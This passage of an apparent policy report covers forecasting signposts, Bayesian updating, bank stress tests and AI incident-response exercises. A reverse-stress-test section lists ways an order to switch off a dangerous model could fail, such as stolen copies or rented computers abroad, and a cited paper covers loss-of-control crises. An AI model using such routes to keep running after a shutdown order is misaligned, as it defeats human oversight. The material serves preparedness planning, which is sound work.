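The signals in the last two rows can both occur in a future where agents are everywhere, because widely used software attracts more criminals and more fines. The tax office should therefore decide how likely each signal is in each scenario before it sees any answers.

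Most of the judgement goes into recombining the forecasts, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative calls recomposition. Experts decide how the forecasts interact, and the result may be a dashboard, a summary or an index. An automated version of Integrated Strategic Forecasting estimated a 20 percent chance that Iran's regime would fall by the end of 2026, according to Mint's *AI models are being used to predict conflict*. Nobody had vetted its inputs or output, which analysts would do for a government client. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) advise US intelligence analysts to use forecasting alongside scenario planning and their other methods, not in place of them.

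### Turning a line of a story into a question

Scoblic and Tetlock apply the clairvoyance test to forecasting questions. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" does not. A scenario line such as "AI agents transform software work" fails badly and may take several drafts to fix.

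| Draft | What the clairvoyant would still need to know |
|---|---|
| Will AI agents transform software work? | By when, whose work, and what counts as transforming it |
| Will AI agents do most software work by 2028? | Whether "most" means hours, code or projects |
| Will companies hire far fewer junior software engineers by mid-2028? | How many fewer, in which country, and who is counting |
| Will there be less than half as many adverts for junior software jobs in this country in January–June 2028 as in January–June 2026? | Which adverts are "junior", and whose count to use |

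The finished question needs a source and a resolution rule. The source could be the national statistics office's monthly count of online job adverts, as published on 1 September 2028. An advert is junior if it asks for two years' experience or less. The answer is yes if the count of junior adverts is below 50 percent of the 2026 count, and no otherwise. If the office changes its categories, a panel of three people, chosen in advance, decides which new category is closest. If the office stops publishing the count, the question is void and is not scored.

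The reworded question is about adverts rather than the work the scenario described. Other questions in the cluster should cover some of what the rewording lost, such as how many engineers companies assign to a typical project or how often they release code that no person has read.

### Updating on a signpost

The education ministry from earlier has to decide how many software course places to fund for students who will finish in 2031. Suppose it divides the possible futures at the end of that year into three classes. In "Assisted", AI does less than half of the work that engineers did in 2024, and companies employ at least three-quarters as many engineers as in 2026. In "Redeployed", AI does more than half of that work, but employment stays at or above the same threshold because engineers move to other tasks. In "Replaced", AI does more than half of that work and employment falls below the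 threshold.

The signpost is a yes to the question about adverts. The ministry's experts think it would be unlikely in Assisted and very likely in Replaced. It could also happen in Redeployed, where companies might keep experienced engineers and hire few beginners. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each class:

P(class | signpost) = P(class) × P(signpost | class) / P(signpost)

| Class | Starting probability | Chance of the signpost in this class | The two multiplied | Probability after the signpost |
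|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | 50% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Redeployed | 30% | 40% | 12% | 36% |
| Replaced | 20% | 80% | 16% | 48% |
| Total | 100% | | 33% | 100%, apart from rounding |

The products add up to 33 percent, which is the overall chance of the signpost appearing, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column. If the signpost appears, the Replaced class goes from least likely to most likely, though its probability is still slightly below 50 percent. If the signpost doesn't appear, the probabilities of the three classes become 67, 27 and 6 percent.

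The ministry can also learn from forecasts before 2028. Its own numbers imply a 33 percent chance of a yes, so if good forecasters already say 60 percent, either its starting probabilities or its column of signpost chances is probably wrong. If the forecasters instead start near 33 percent and rise to 60 on news about hiring, the ministry can average the probabilities after a yes and after a no, weighting them 60 and 40 percent. The classes then stand at 36, 33 and 31 percent. This assumes that the news affects the probabilities of the classes only by changing the forecast for the adverts.

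Only some of these numbers can be scored. Forecasters will get a score for the adverts in 2028 and another for the classes after 2031. But only one class will happen, so nobody will be able to test the experts' estimates for the signpost in the other two.

The ministry has also left out a fourth class, in which AI does less than half of the work and jobs fall anyway. This could happen if lenders stop financing software companies or employers move the work abroad. Suppose the ministry gives this class 10 percent and reduces the others in proportion, to 45, 27 and 18 percent. The result then depends on how likely the signpost is in the fourth class.

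| Class | No fourth class | Signpost 10% likely in the fourth | Signpost 50% likely in the fourth | Signpost 90% likely in the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted | 15% | 15% | 13% | 12% |
| Redeployed | 36% | 35% | 31% | 28% |
| Replaced | 48% | 47% | 41% | 37% |
| Fourth class | – | 3% | 14% | 23% |

Replaced stays a third more likely than Redeployed in every column, because the fourth class takes probability from the others in proportion. But the probability of Replaced can fall from nearly one in two to little more than one in three. Jobs fall in both Replaced and the fourth class, so the ministry might fund fewer places in either case, but it would be a mistake to close courses for good because of a temporary shortage of credit. Nobody can say how likely the signpost is in a class that nobody has imagined, so it is better to try several values, as here, and report the range.

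### What an answer is worth

Value of information is the amount by which an answer would be expected to improve a decision. To work it out, the ministry needs to know where its choice changes. Leaving the fourth class aside, suppose that funding all the places would waste $100 million if jobs fall, and that cutting them would cost the country $60 million in missing engineers if jobs hold up. With a probability p that jobs fall, funding in full has an expected cost of 100p and cutting has an expected cost of 60(1 − p). They are equal when

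p = 60 / (60 + 100) = 37.5 percent

The ministry should fund all the places below that point and cut them above it. At the starting 20 percent, it should fund them all, at an expected cost of $20 million.

The value of learning about the adverts before deciding is

value of information = C − [P(yes) × C(yes) + P(no) × C(no)]

where C is the expected cost of the best choice now, and C(yes) and C(no) are the expected costs of the best choice after each answer. After a yes, the chance of Replaced is 48 percent, so the ministry cuts places and expects a cost of $30.9 million. After a no, the chance is 6 percent, so it funds in full and expects a cost of $6 million. Weighted by 33 and 67 percent, these come to $14.2 million, which makes the answer worth $5.8 million. That is the most the ministry should pay to have it in time, including any cost of waiting. Funding places one year at a time until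 2028 would be worthwhile if it costs less than that.

An answer has no value for this decision if it can't move the ministry across the 37.5 percent threshold or if it arrives after the last date for changing course. This filter is stricter than selecting drivers that are important and uncertain, the criteria that Integrated Strategic Forecasting adapts from the British government's foresight guidance.

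### Conditional forecasts and the effects of actions

Many useful forecasting questions are conditional. RAND describes a study of where to station NATO forces that breaks the risk of a Russian invasion of the Baltic states into smaller questions, such as how long Russia would take to rebuild its tank forces once the fighting in Ukraine had ended. Officials can prepare for that period, but they can't tell from a probability of invasion alone when the danger would grow or what it would depend on.

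Conditional forecasts are also the natural way to compare policies, but they can mislead. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The answer may be yes because a bad economy helped them win and then continued, so it wouldn't show that their victory did any harm.

The same thing can happen with AI safety law. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI developments over the next few years are alarming and a 70 percent chance that they are calm. Parliament has an 80 percent chance of passing a strict law in the alarming case and a 20 percent chance in the calm one. In both cases, the law cuts the chance of a serious incident by two-fifths.

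| | Chance of an incident with the law | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| If AI is alarming | 30% | 50% |
| If AI is calm | 3% | 5% |
| Conditional forecast, given what parliament does | 20% | 9% |
| Effect of the choice itself | 11% | 18.5% |

A forecaster who answers the conditional question correctly will say that an incident is more than twice as likely if the law passes, because parliament mostly passes it when things are going badly. An official deciding whether to support the law needs the last row, which applies the same 30 and 70 percent to both columns.

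One remedy is to include the common cause in the condition. Forecasters would estimate the chance of an incident with and without the law, first assuming that AI is alarming and then assuming that it is calm. Ten yes-or-no conditions of this kind produce 1,024 combinations, too many for people but not for AI forecasters, which Alexander reports now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. He adds that at least one company works in roughly this way, though nobody has studied how well it does. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute is now testing them on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. Governments can't replay events to test a law, so a causal forecast about one will always depend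 on someone having thought of the right common causes.

### How the link fails

A signpost is of little use if it is about as likely in every scenario. *AI and Its Consequences* contains a question about whether a leading AI system would score over 90 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in existing software, by the end of August 2026, and gives it an 85 percent chance. The question is good for tracking what AI can do, but it would be nearly useless to the ministry. If the chance of a yes is 95 percent in Assisted, 97 percent in Redeployed and 99 percent in Replaced, a yes raises the probability of Replaced only from 20 percent to 21 percent.

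Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues report that leading ones often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too close to full marks for the benchmark to distinguish between them. Test questions can leak into training data too. A forecast for 2030 that depends on a benchmark from 2026 may therefore resolve yes in every scenario. It is safer to use a private test, or one that researchers update with new questions each month, or to ask about the length of task that agents can finish.

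Other questions have clear answers but measure the wrong thing. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools than without them, yet believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are old now, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason for caution about any question settled by a survey, including this report's example of whether AI will do more than half of software work. The survey should ask companies for records of hours, not impressions. Sarma and colleagues propose reconsidering forecasts of slow progress if AI automates more than half of AI research. They also point out that such automation might be needed just to keep progress at its present speed, so planners would have to measure progress as well.

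Planners can also count the same evidence several times. Suppose the ministry tracks job adverts on three websites, the answer for each is yes, and the probabilities in the first table apply to each. If the ministry treats the three answers as independent, the probability of Replaced rises to 84 percent. If all three sites carry the same adverts, it should stay at 48 percent. Scoblic and Tetlock compare a good cluster to a diversified set of investments, which works only if the investments don't all rise and fall together.

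Forecasts may be biased in one direction. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often things happened, but showed a systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, citing the 5 percent chance they gave in the summer of 2026 to AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. A ministry that updates on forecasts of AI capability before they resolve may therefore move too slowly. Publishing forecasts can also change the outcome, since students who read that software jobs will vanish may choose other courses.

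Events that fit no scenario are the hardest to handle, and people often miss them at the time. Axios' *A new science of prediction* notes that journalists ignored the 2012 paper on the gene-editing method CRISPR, which won its discoverers a Nobel Prize eight years later. Even when planners notice such an event, updating their probabilities may not show that it fits no scenario. Suppose that in 2028 the country's largest insurer refuses to cover any software written by AI agents, and that the ministry had given this a 5 percent chance in each of its three classes. Bayes' rule then leaves the classes at 50, 30 and 20 percent. If the ministry had kept 10 percent for "something else" and given the refusal a 50 percent chance there, the probability of "something else" would rise to 53 percent. When an event was improbable in every class, the planners should stop updating and write new scenarios.

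## Testing policies and plans against severe scenarios

A ministry can have good forecasts and still not know how its plan would fail. To find out, planners can pick a severe scenario, assume it happens, and work through on paper how it would affect the plan. They don't need to know how likely the scenario is until they decide how much to spend on fixing the weaknesses they find. Bank supervisors have more practice with this kind of test than anyone working on AI.

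### A recession on paper

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has run a stress test on large banks every year since 2011. For each test it writes a baseline scenario, which stays close to the average forecast of private economists, and a "severely adverse" scenario. Both give quarterly values for 28 variables, including unemployment, share prices and mortgage rates.

The severe scenario in the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) starts with investors suddenly refusing to take risks. Share prices collapse, companies cut jobs and investment, and much of the world goes into recession. The Fed sets most of the scenario's numbers using written rules it calls guides.

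| Variable | How the Fed sets it | Value in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Rises to at least 10 percent and peaks after six to eight quarters | 10 percent in the seventh quarter, up from 4.5 |
| Share prices | Fall further the more they have risen lately | Down 58 percent |
| House prices | Fall less when houses are cheaper relative to incomes | Down 30 percent |
| Commercial property prices | Fall by 30 to 45 percent | Down 39 percent |
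| Output in the euro area, Britain and Japan | Falls short of the baseline by as much as in the 2007–2009 crisis | About 7.5 percent below the baseline |
| US output | An economic model works it out from the path of unemployment | Down 4.6 percent |

Where a guide allows a range, the Fed mostly chose a value about two-thirds of the way towards the severe end. The numbers in any scenario have to be consistent with each other, and the Fed uses an economic model to ensure this, but the result depends on the model. Unemployment peaked at 10 percent in both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios, but US output fell by 7.8 percent in the 2025 scenario and by less in the 2026 one. The Fed attributes the smaller fall to its new model and to different starting conditions.

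The Fed then applies the scenario to each bank's loans and investments. It estimates the bank's losses, income and expenses, and from these how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) the bank would have left. The main measure is the common equity tier 1 ratio, which is roughly that capital divided by the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Banks with large trading businesses are also tested against a sudden market shock, and some must assume that their largest trading partner defaults.

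Some banks have to make the same calculations themselves. Other US regulators issue scenarios for this, also with 28 variables, and the banks had until 5 April 2026 to submit their results, according to regreport.info's *Agencies release stress test scenarios with 28 variables for ’26* (2026).

In the stress test results that the Federal Reserve (2026) published in June, 32 banks had combined projected losses of $708 billion. Their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent, against a required minimum of 4.5 percent, and every bank stayed above its minimum. The Fed normally uses the results to set each bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital the bank must hold above the minimum. In 2026 it kept the old buffers in place until 2027 while it revised its models.

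The Fed says repeatedly that its severe scenario is not a forecast. Its rule for share prices makes the scenario harsher after a good year, because the Fed wants banks to build up capital in good times. Demanding more capital during a recession could lead banks to lend less and make the recession worse. The 58 percent fall in share prices therefore reflects how much they had risen in 2025, not how likely a crash is. A bank that passes could survive this recession, according to the Fed's models, but its directors still don't know how likely such a recession is or how the bank would cope with a different one.

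### When banks can see the test coming

In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its stress-test models and to invite public comment on each year's scenarios before using them. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of bank supervision, argued that outside comments would expose faults in the models and make the test fairer. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, voted against the plan. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would buy the assets whose risks the published models underestimate. They could also add temporary protection that would cut their losses in the test but that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. He expected banks to neglect their own risk management, so that the whole banking system would share the Fed's blind spots and the test would provide "illusory comfort".

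Another governor, Lisa Cook, had a narrower worry about the 2026 test. The Fed published its draft scenarios in October 2025 but tested the banks on their balance sheets at the end of December. In *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Cook (2026) said that this gave banks "a window to change their answers". She supported freezing the buffers, which removed most of the reward for changing their balance sheets that year.

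Neither governor offered measurements of how much banks would adjust. Barr complained that the Fed acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate the effect on capital. The objections rest on banks' incentives, which are strong because a lower buffer lets a bank pay more to its shareholders.

The Fed's board voted six to one in September 2026 to adopt changes to its bank stress tests, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's results over two years. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without changing the total much. In December, the banks' trade groups dropped a lawsuit against the tests, according to *Bank Groups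 Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026).

The final rules partly address gaming. The Fed will test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks and count the more damaging one, so preparing for only one won't be enough. Cook would add exploratory scenarios to look for unusual weaknesses. Because these wouldn't affect a bank's capital requirement, banks would have little reason to game them.

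A government that wanted to test AI companies' emergency plans would have to decide how much to publish in advance. If it published the scenario, each company could prepare an answer to that specific scenario, but if it published nothing, companies could reasonably call the test arbitrary. A sensible compromise is to publish the method and last year's scenarios but keep this year's secret until the test starts.

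### Starting from the failure

The Fed's test shows that banks would survive a specific hypothetical recession, but not how severe a recession would have to be for them to fail. In reverse stress testing, planners address that question by first defining what would count as failure for the plan or institution, then working backwards to the events that could cause it.

A rough reverse stress test is possible with the June results. Barr estimated that one percentage point of the capital ratio equals about $115 billion. To fall from 11.2 percent to the 4.5 percent minimum, the banks would have to lose about another $770 billion, which would more than double the losses in the scenario. An analyst would then look for events that could cause losses that large, such as a deeper fall in property prices or a bad loss on an asset that the models treat as safe. The real breaking point is probably nearer,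 because weaker banks would fail long before the average ratio reached the minimum, and Barr points out that the Fed's test ignores the damage that troubled banks do to each other.

Reverse tests suit AI because planners have no equivalent of the 2007–2009 financial crisis on which to base a scenario. They can't say how severe a "severe" AI incident should be, but they can define what would count as failure of their own plan. Suppose a country's emergency plan relies on ordering a developer to switch off a dangerous model. The plan has failed if copies of the model are still running a week after the order. Planners can then work backward to possible causes. Thieves might have copied the model before the order, or it might be running on rented computers abroad. A court might suspend the order, or the government might hesitate to enforce it because hospitals depend on the model.

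Planners should then look for the mildest version of each cause that would still break the plan. The plan could fail without a superintelligent AI if the model is popular, the problem arises on a weekend and a judge wants to hear the company's side. Such ordinary causes make the exercise hard to dismiss as science fiction. But the list of causes can look complete when it isn't, just as people shown a partial list of reasons why a car might not start overlooked the missing ones. It helps to have someone who didn't write the plan add to the list.

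### Rating a government's abilities against 28 crises

A single severe scenario tests a plan against one kind of trouble. In an August 2026 paper, Mengesha and colleagues use a four-step method to test a government's abilities against a library of AI crises.

To choose the scenarios, the team first declared three yes-or-no axes for each of four classes of crisis. For cyberattacks, the axes are whether someone intended the harm, whether only a few actors have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without a person's approval. Three axes give eight combinations per class, and the team looked for a published scenario to fit each, taking the most severe if several fitted. Four classes of eight would make 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations seem to have no scenario.

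They then list 65 capabilities a government might need. Each pairs an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use.

In the third step, raters score each capability against each scenario. They answer yes or no on whether the crisis calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate, on three-point scales, how much the capability would help and how much harm using it would do. They work through the crisis in order and stop at the first moment when the government would have a reason to act, would know that it did, and could reach the target. This prevents them from giving credit for a shutdown that officials could have ordered only with hindsight.

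The last step is to apply a decision rule, which states what a government wants from its capabilities. A capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it satisfies the rule. The table uses invented ratings to apply the five rules to two capabilities in one crisis that threatens human survival. Cutting off rented computers would stop the crisis but hurt other customers. Alerting the right agencies would only partly help but would do no harm. The response would fail without either.

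| Rule | The capability must | Cut off computers | Alert agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe harm | Yes | Yes |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe harm | Yes | No |
| Do-no-harm | Help at least partly, at no cost beyond money and effort | No | Yes |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly and have no substitute | Yes | Yes |
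| Worst-case | Do the same in a crisis that threatens human survival | Yes | Yes |

In the pilot, acting jointly with other countries and mobilising institutions both ranked near the top under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that, if this result holds up, a government could start work before settling how much risk it will accept. But the rules overlap, because four of the five accept a capability that helps only partly. A capability that helps a little in many crises will therefore do well under all four. Under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions fell to 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a model already in use ranked first with 32 percent. A government that cares most about stopping a crisis should therefore not assume that better coordination is the first thing to invest in.

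The pilot also suggests that partial preparation is likely to fail in some crises. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the raters judged 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated to be indispensable. If the response needs all 12, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of working, it succeeds only 28 percent of the time. Governments could improvise more of the capabilities they need against biological attacks and cyberattacks, where existing agencies can do some of the work.

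These results rest on limited evidence. The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They call the ratings underpowered and the ranking tentative. The ratings also assume a generically competent government, so a real one would have to check what its own agencies can do. A government could sensibly adopt the method now but should redo the ratings with its own experts. It should also add milder crises, since only 14 percent of the library fits the slowest of the British government's 2030 scenarios.

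### Robust decision making

The pilot draws on robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out at RAND in 2003. Planners start with a plan, test it in a large number of futures, and look for what the futures in which it fails have in common. They then change the plan and test it again, considering probabilities only at the end, if at all. Planners usually agree on a forecast first and then choose the best plan for it.

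Suppose the country from an earlier section, which is deciding how to get AI for its public services, has a budget of $1.9 billion and plans to rent from American companies. This would cost $1 billion over ten years at today's prices, plus another $500 million to recover if the US cuts off access. A second version of the plan adds a tested fallback, an open-weight model that officials practise switching to. The fallback costs $200 million but reduces the cost of a cut-off to $100 million. The table shows the total cost of each version in billions of dollars, with failures in bold.

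| Average price over ten years | Rent, access kept | Rent, access cut | Rent with fallback, access kept | Rent with fallback, access cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Today's | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| One and a half times today's | 1.5 | **2.0** | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Double today's | **2.0** | **2.5** | **2.2** | **2.3** |

Renting alone fails if prices double, or if they rise by half and the US also cuts off access. With the fallback, the plan fails only if prices double. The fallback adds $200 million to the cost of renting whenever access continues, but the country no longer has to forecast US export policy to know whether it can afford the plan. It only has to judge how likely prices are to double, and perhaps ask suppliers for a price cap.

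Analysts normally test a policy or plan by using a computer model to simulate it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. Like the scenario program whose model had no railway, this method can't find a failure that the model leaves out.

### Making advocates write the story

Most proposals for AI policy are too vague to test in this way. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests an easier first check, requiring advocates to write a plausible story in which their policy makes the world better. While writing, the advocate keeps asking what happens next and whether everyone involved is acting in their own interests. If a country in the story keeps to a treaty that it would gain by breaking, the advocate has to explain why.

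The project's writers use their own draft as an example. They wanted the US and China in their story to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. They noticed that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and moved it up their list of real-world policies. This is only the writers' account, but it describes a specific mistake that an abstract argument for a treaty could easily have hidden.

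A policy can also turn out to have little effect in a scenario. The writers give the example of a law that makes AI companies liable for harm they cause. In their scenario, a company fears losing control of its best model but has a Chinese rival two months behind, and the law does little to change what the company does next. Supporters of the law can answer that they are worried about criminals misusing AI, in which case there will still be courts and companies to sue. The writers accept this answer, but suggest that anyone defending a modest policy should ask how far they had to depart from the future they usually expect before the policy mattered.

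Scenario scrutiny sets a deliberately low bar because the plan's advocate chooses the scenario, whereas in a stress test someone who wants to break the plan chooses it. If the advocate can't produce any story, that counts heavily against the policy, but producing one proves little. The method's proponents warn that a story's detail can sway its author as well as its readers. One reader objected that leaders often act from pride or on a whim, so a story in which everyone follows their interests may be less realistic than it seems.

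### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project applied its own test at full length in July 2026 with *AI 2040*, which introduces its scenario, Plan A, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the US and China make a deal that delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe a deal that each side can verify, followed by a decade spent making AI safe and spreading its power widely. The world economy still grows about 200-fold in the 2030s.

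Critics have mostly attacked the politics. Semafor wrote that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which world leaders put aside greed and self-interest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, replied that the aim was careful analysis more than persuasion, and he hoped people with more political skill would build something compelling from it. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that politicians would get past its stranger ideas. One reader of the announcement admired the detail but asked why the US government never takes over the AI companies, which could be popular with voters.

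Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* defends the scenario as a minimum standard for judging other proposals. When a politician proposes banning data centres or cutting safety rules to beat China, voters can ask whether that politician knows where the proposal leads, and whether the result is as good as Plan A. The post also acknowledges that the scenario has America making "only good choices" while other countries behave naturally, including by trying to thwart America when that serves them.

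This assumption weakens the floor. Plan A is tested against foreign cheating but not American mistakes, so a rival plan that allows for ordinary American politics will look worse than Plan A even if it would work better. A fair comparison would test both plans against the same setbacks, such as a new president withdrawing from the deal in 2033. If Plan A's verification technology would still be useful after that, governments have a reason to build it whatever they think of the rest of the plan.

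Some readers of Astral Codex Ten asked what the downsides of the plan would be if AI progressed slowly, since a treaty would then delay useful inventions for little benefit. Answering them requires comparing several plans across several futures, because a story about one fast-moving future doesn't show how the plan would work in a slow one.

### Regret, and how much probability a choice needs

Suppose a government is choosing between three plans for AI emergencies. The light plan relies on companies' own safeguards. The prepared plan funds a response team and gives it legal powers in advance. The strict plan also limits which models companies may release. The government tests each plan against three futures, in which AI incidents are mild, moderate or severe. The scores are invented, and higher scores are better.

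Regret, shown in brackets, is the gap between what a plan achieves in a scenario and what the best plan for that scenario would achieve.

| Plan | Mild | Middling | Severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 (0) | 4 (2) | −20 (22) | 22 |
| Prepared | 7 (3) | 6 (0) | −5 (7) | 7 |
| Strict | 2 (8) | 4 (2) | 2 (0) | 8 |

A planner who refuses to use probabilities can choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is the prepared plan, or the plan with the best worst outcome, which is the strict plan because it never scores below 2. The regret rule is fragile here. If the severe scenario's author made it slightly harsher, so that the prepared plan scored −7 instead of −5, that plan's largest regret would rise to 9 and the rule would choose the strict plan, whose largest regret is 8. Adding a fourth plan that scores 0, 0 and 4 would also switch the choice to the strict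 plan, even though the rule would not choose the new plan itself, whose largest regret is 10. The new plan raises the best severe result from 2 to 4, which raises the prepared plan's largest regret to 9 and leaves the strict plan's at 8.

A rough probability is a better guide. Suppose that the middling case has a 30 percent chance and the severe case a chance of p, which leaves 70 percent minus p for the mild case. The expected results are

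light: 10(0.7 − p) + 4(0.3) − 20p = 8.2 − 30p

prepared: 7(0.7 − p) + 6(0.3) − 5p = 6.7 − 12p

strict: 2(0.7 − p) + 4(0.3) + 2p = 2.6

The light and prepared plans are equal when 18p = 1.5, so p is about 8 percent. The prepared and strict plans are equal when 12p = 4.1, so p is about 34 percent. The light plan is best when p is below 8 percent, the prepared plan when p is between 8 and 34 percent, and the strict plan when p is above 34 percent.

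If one adviser puts the probability of the severe case at 12 percent and another at 30 percent, the prepared plan is the better choice under either estimate, so the government has no reason to pay for a better forecast or to make them agree. If they say 5 percent and 15 percent, the choice depends on who is right. Choosing the prepared plan loses 0.6 points if the probability is 5 percent, and choosing the light plan loses 1.2 points if it is 15 percent, so a government that trusts both advisers equally should choose the prepared plan.

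The 30 percent chance of the middling case was a guess, so it needs checking too. If that chance is 10 percent, the prepared plan is best between about 14 and 39 percent. If it is 50 percent, the range is about 3 to 29 percent. The prepared plan is therefore best between about 14 and 29 percent under all three estimates. Below 14 percent, the government needs to think harder about how likely the middling case is before it chooses the light plan.

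## Running exercises that test incident response

A plan can look good on paper and still fail because the people carrying it out don't know who is in charge or have never used the off switch. Incident response is what an organisation does from when something goes wrong until operations are back to normal. To test it, planners have to put the people responsible through a scenario and watch what they do.

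Few organisations have run incident response exercises for AI. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,800 security professionals by ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, 64 percent said their organisation had never run an exercise about an AI incident, and 8 percent said it ran them regularly. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) adds that 17 percent include AI incidents in wider cyber exercises. The 8 percent figure also appears elsewhere, such as in a CIO Talk Network advert for a workshop, but it comes from this one survey.

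The figures vary a lot by region. ISACA's *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* (2026) reports that 71 percent of European organisations have run no AI exercises and that 3 percent have mature written instructions for AI incidents. The New Indian Express' *Most Indian firms lack AI-specific cyber incident response plans* (2026) reports that 49 percent in India have run none and 21 percent run them regularly, but only 147 Indians answered. Some of the variation may come from who chose to respond. Security staff may not hear about a drill in the customer-service department, and ISACA sells training, so it has an interest in finding a gap. Even so, the figures would have to be badly wrong for most organisations to be rehearsing.

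A separate ISACA poll asked about stopping an AI system. Of more than 3,400 respondents, 56 percent didn't know how quickly they could halt one after a security incident, according to ISACA (2026). Only 12 percent said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly, ISACA reports. Having a plan is evidently the easy part. TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make* cites a survey of 600 senior security staff in which 99 percent had a formal response plan and 73 percent would not be fully ready to use it tomorrow. (Sygnia, the company behind that survey, sells incident response.)

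### Discussion exercises and live ones

A tabletop exercise takes a few hours and can show that two departments each think the other is in charge. But because participants only talk, someone can say "we'd have that server off in ten minutes" and nobody finds out whether it's true. In a live exercise, technical staff respond to a staged incident on real systems or copies of them, which tests whether they can do what they say.

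Cyber Coalition, NATO's largest cyberdefence exercise, is held live on simulated networks run from Tallinn. In 2026 about 1,800 soldiers and civilians from 29 member states and five partner countries took part over seven days, most of them connecting from home. The Irish Times (2026) reports that teams that had previously defended an imaginary ally now defended digital versions of their own countries, while NATO hackers played the enemy and a feed of alarming headlines added pressure. Ireland, one of the partners, chose to defend its energy sector. Its team of more than 90 worked in a Dublin barracks and included 18 people from the electricity company ESB. Lawyers sat with them to work out what international law and cooperation agreements allowed.

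During the exercise, a map showed which countries' virtual power grids were still running. One of Ireland's two teams lost its grid for 10 or 15 minutes, and the other never did. A discussion could not have measured this. But the result only shows how these teams coped with these hackers, and the planners used no AI. A senior NATO official said the same week that AI could cut the time between an attacker finding a flaw and exploiting it from years to hours or even minutes. Recovering in 15 minutes from human hackers is therefore weak evidence about how a team would cope with an attack by AI agents.

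Most organisations should start with a discussion exercise, because there's little point in timing engineers who don't yet know whose orders to follow. The two kinds of exercise also work well together, as in the following example.

### A refund agent that has been wrong since Thursday

Suppose a British online retailer uses an AI agent to decide on and pay refunds. The agent handles 50 requests an hour around the clock, or 1,200 a day. At 18:00 on a Thursday, the supplier updates the agent, and it starts getting one refund in ten wrong. Some customers who return a single item get the price of the whole order, and others get too little. Nobody notices until Monday. The details are invented, apart from the law.

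**Choosing what to test.** Hurley, writing for IT Brew, quotes a consultant who starts by asking clients why they want an exercise, and a researcher who warns that people without a clear aim end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons". The retailer's aim is to find out whether the staff on duty on an ordinary Monday can stop the agent and tell the right people. It can leave the question of why the update went wrong for later.

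The participants are the people who would make the decisions in a real incident: the duty customer-service manager, the duty engineer, the finance director, the data-protection lead, a press officer and someone from the supplier's support desk. The chief executive does not take part, because nobody would call them about refunds on a Monday morning. Before the exercise, the organiser checks who could switch the agent off.

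| Person | Sees the complaints | May order the agent off | Has the login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty customer-service manager | Yes | No | No |
| Duty engineer | No | No | Yes |
| Operations director | No | Yes | No |
| Supplier's support desk | No | No, needs the operations director's written request | Yes |

Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) suggest in *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* that even small companies using AI should name an executive responsible for it, keep a list of its uses, and have procedures that let people override it where the consequences matter. The retailer has made its operations director responsible for AI, but it has no override procedure that works without that person.

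Organisers write the starting situation and the new information they will release at set times, each piece of which is called an inject. A good inject forces a decision, and the best complications are ordinary. One consultant Hurley interviewed writes in a chief information officer stuck in an elevator, and the retailer's organiser puts the operations director on a plane.

| Scenario time | What participants learn | What it tests |
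|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Customer service has had 60 complaints about refunds since Friday, three times the usual number | Whether anyone suspects the agent |
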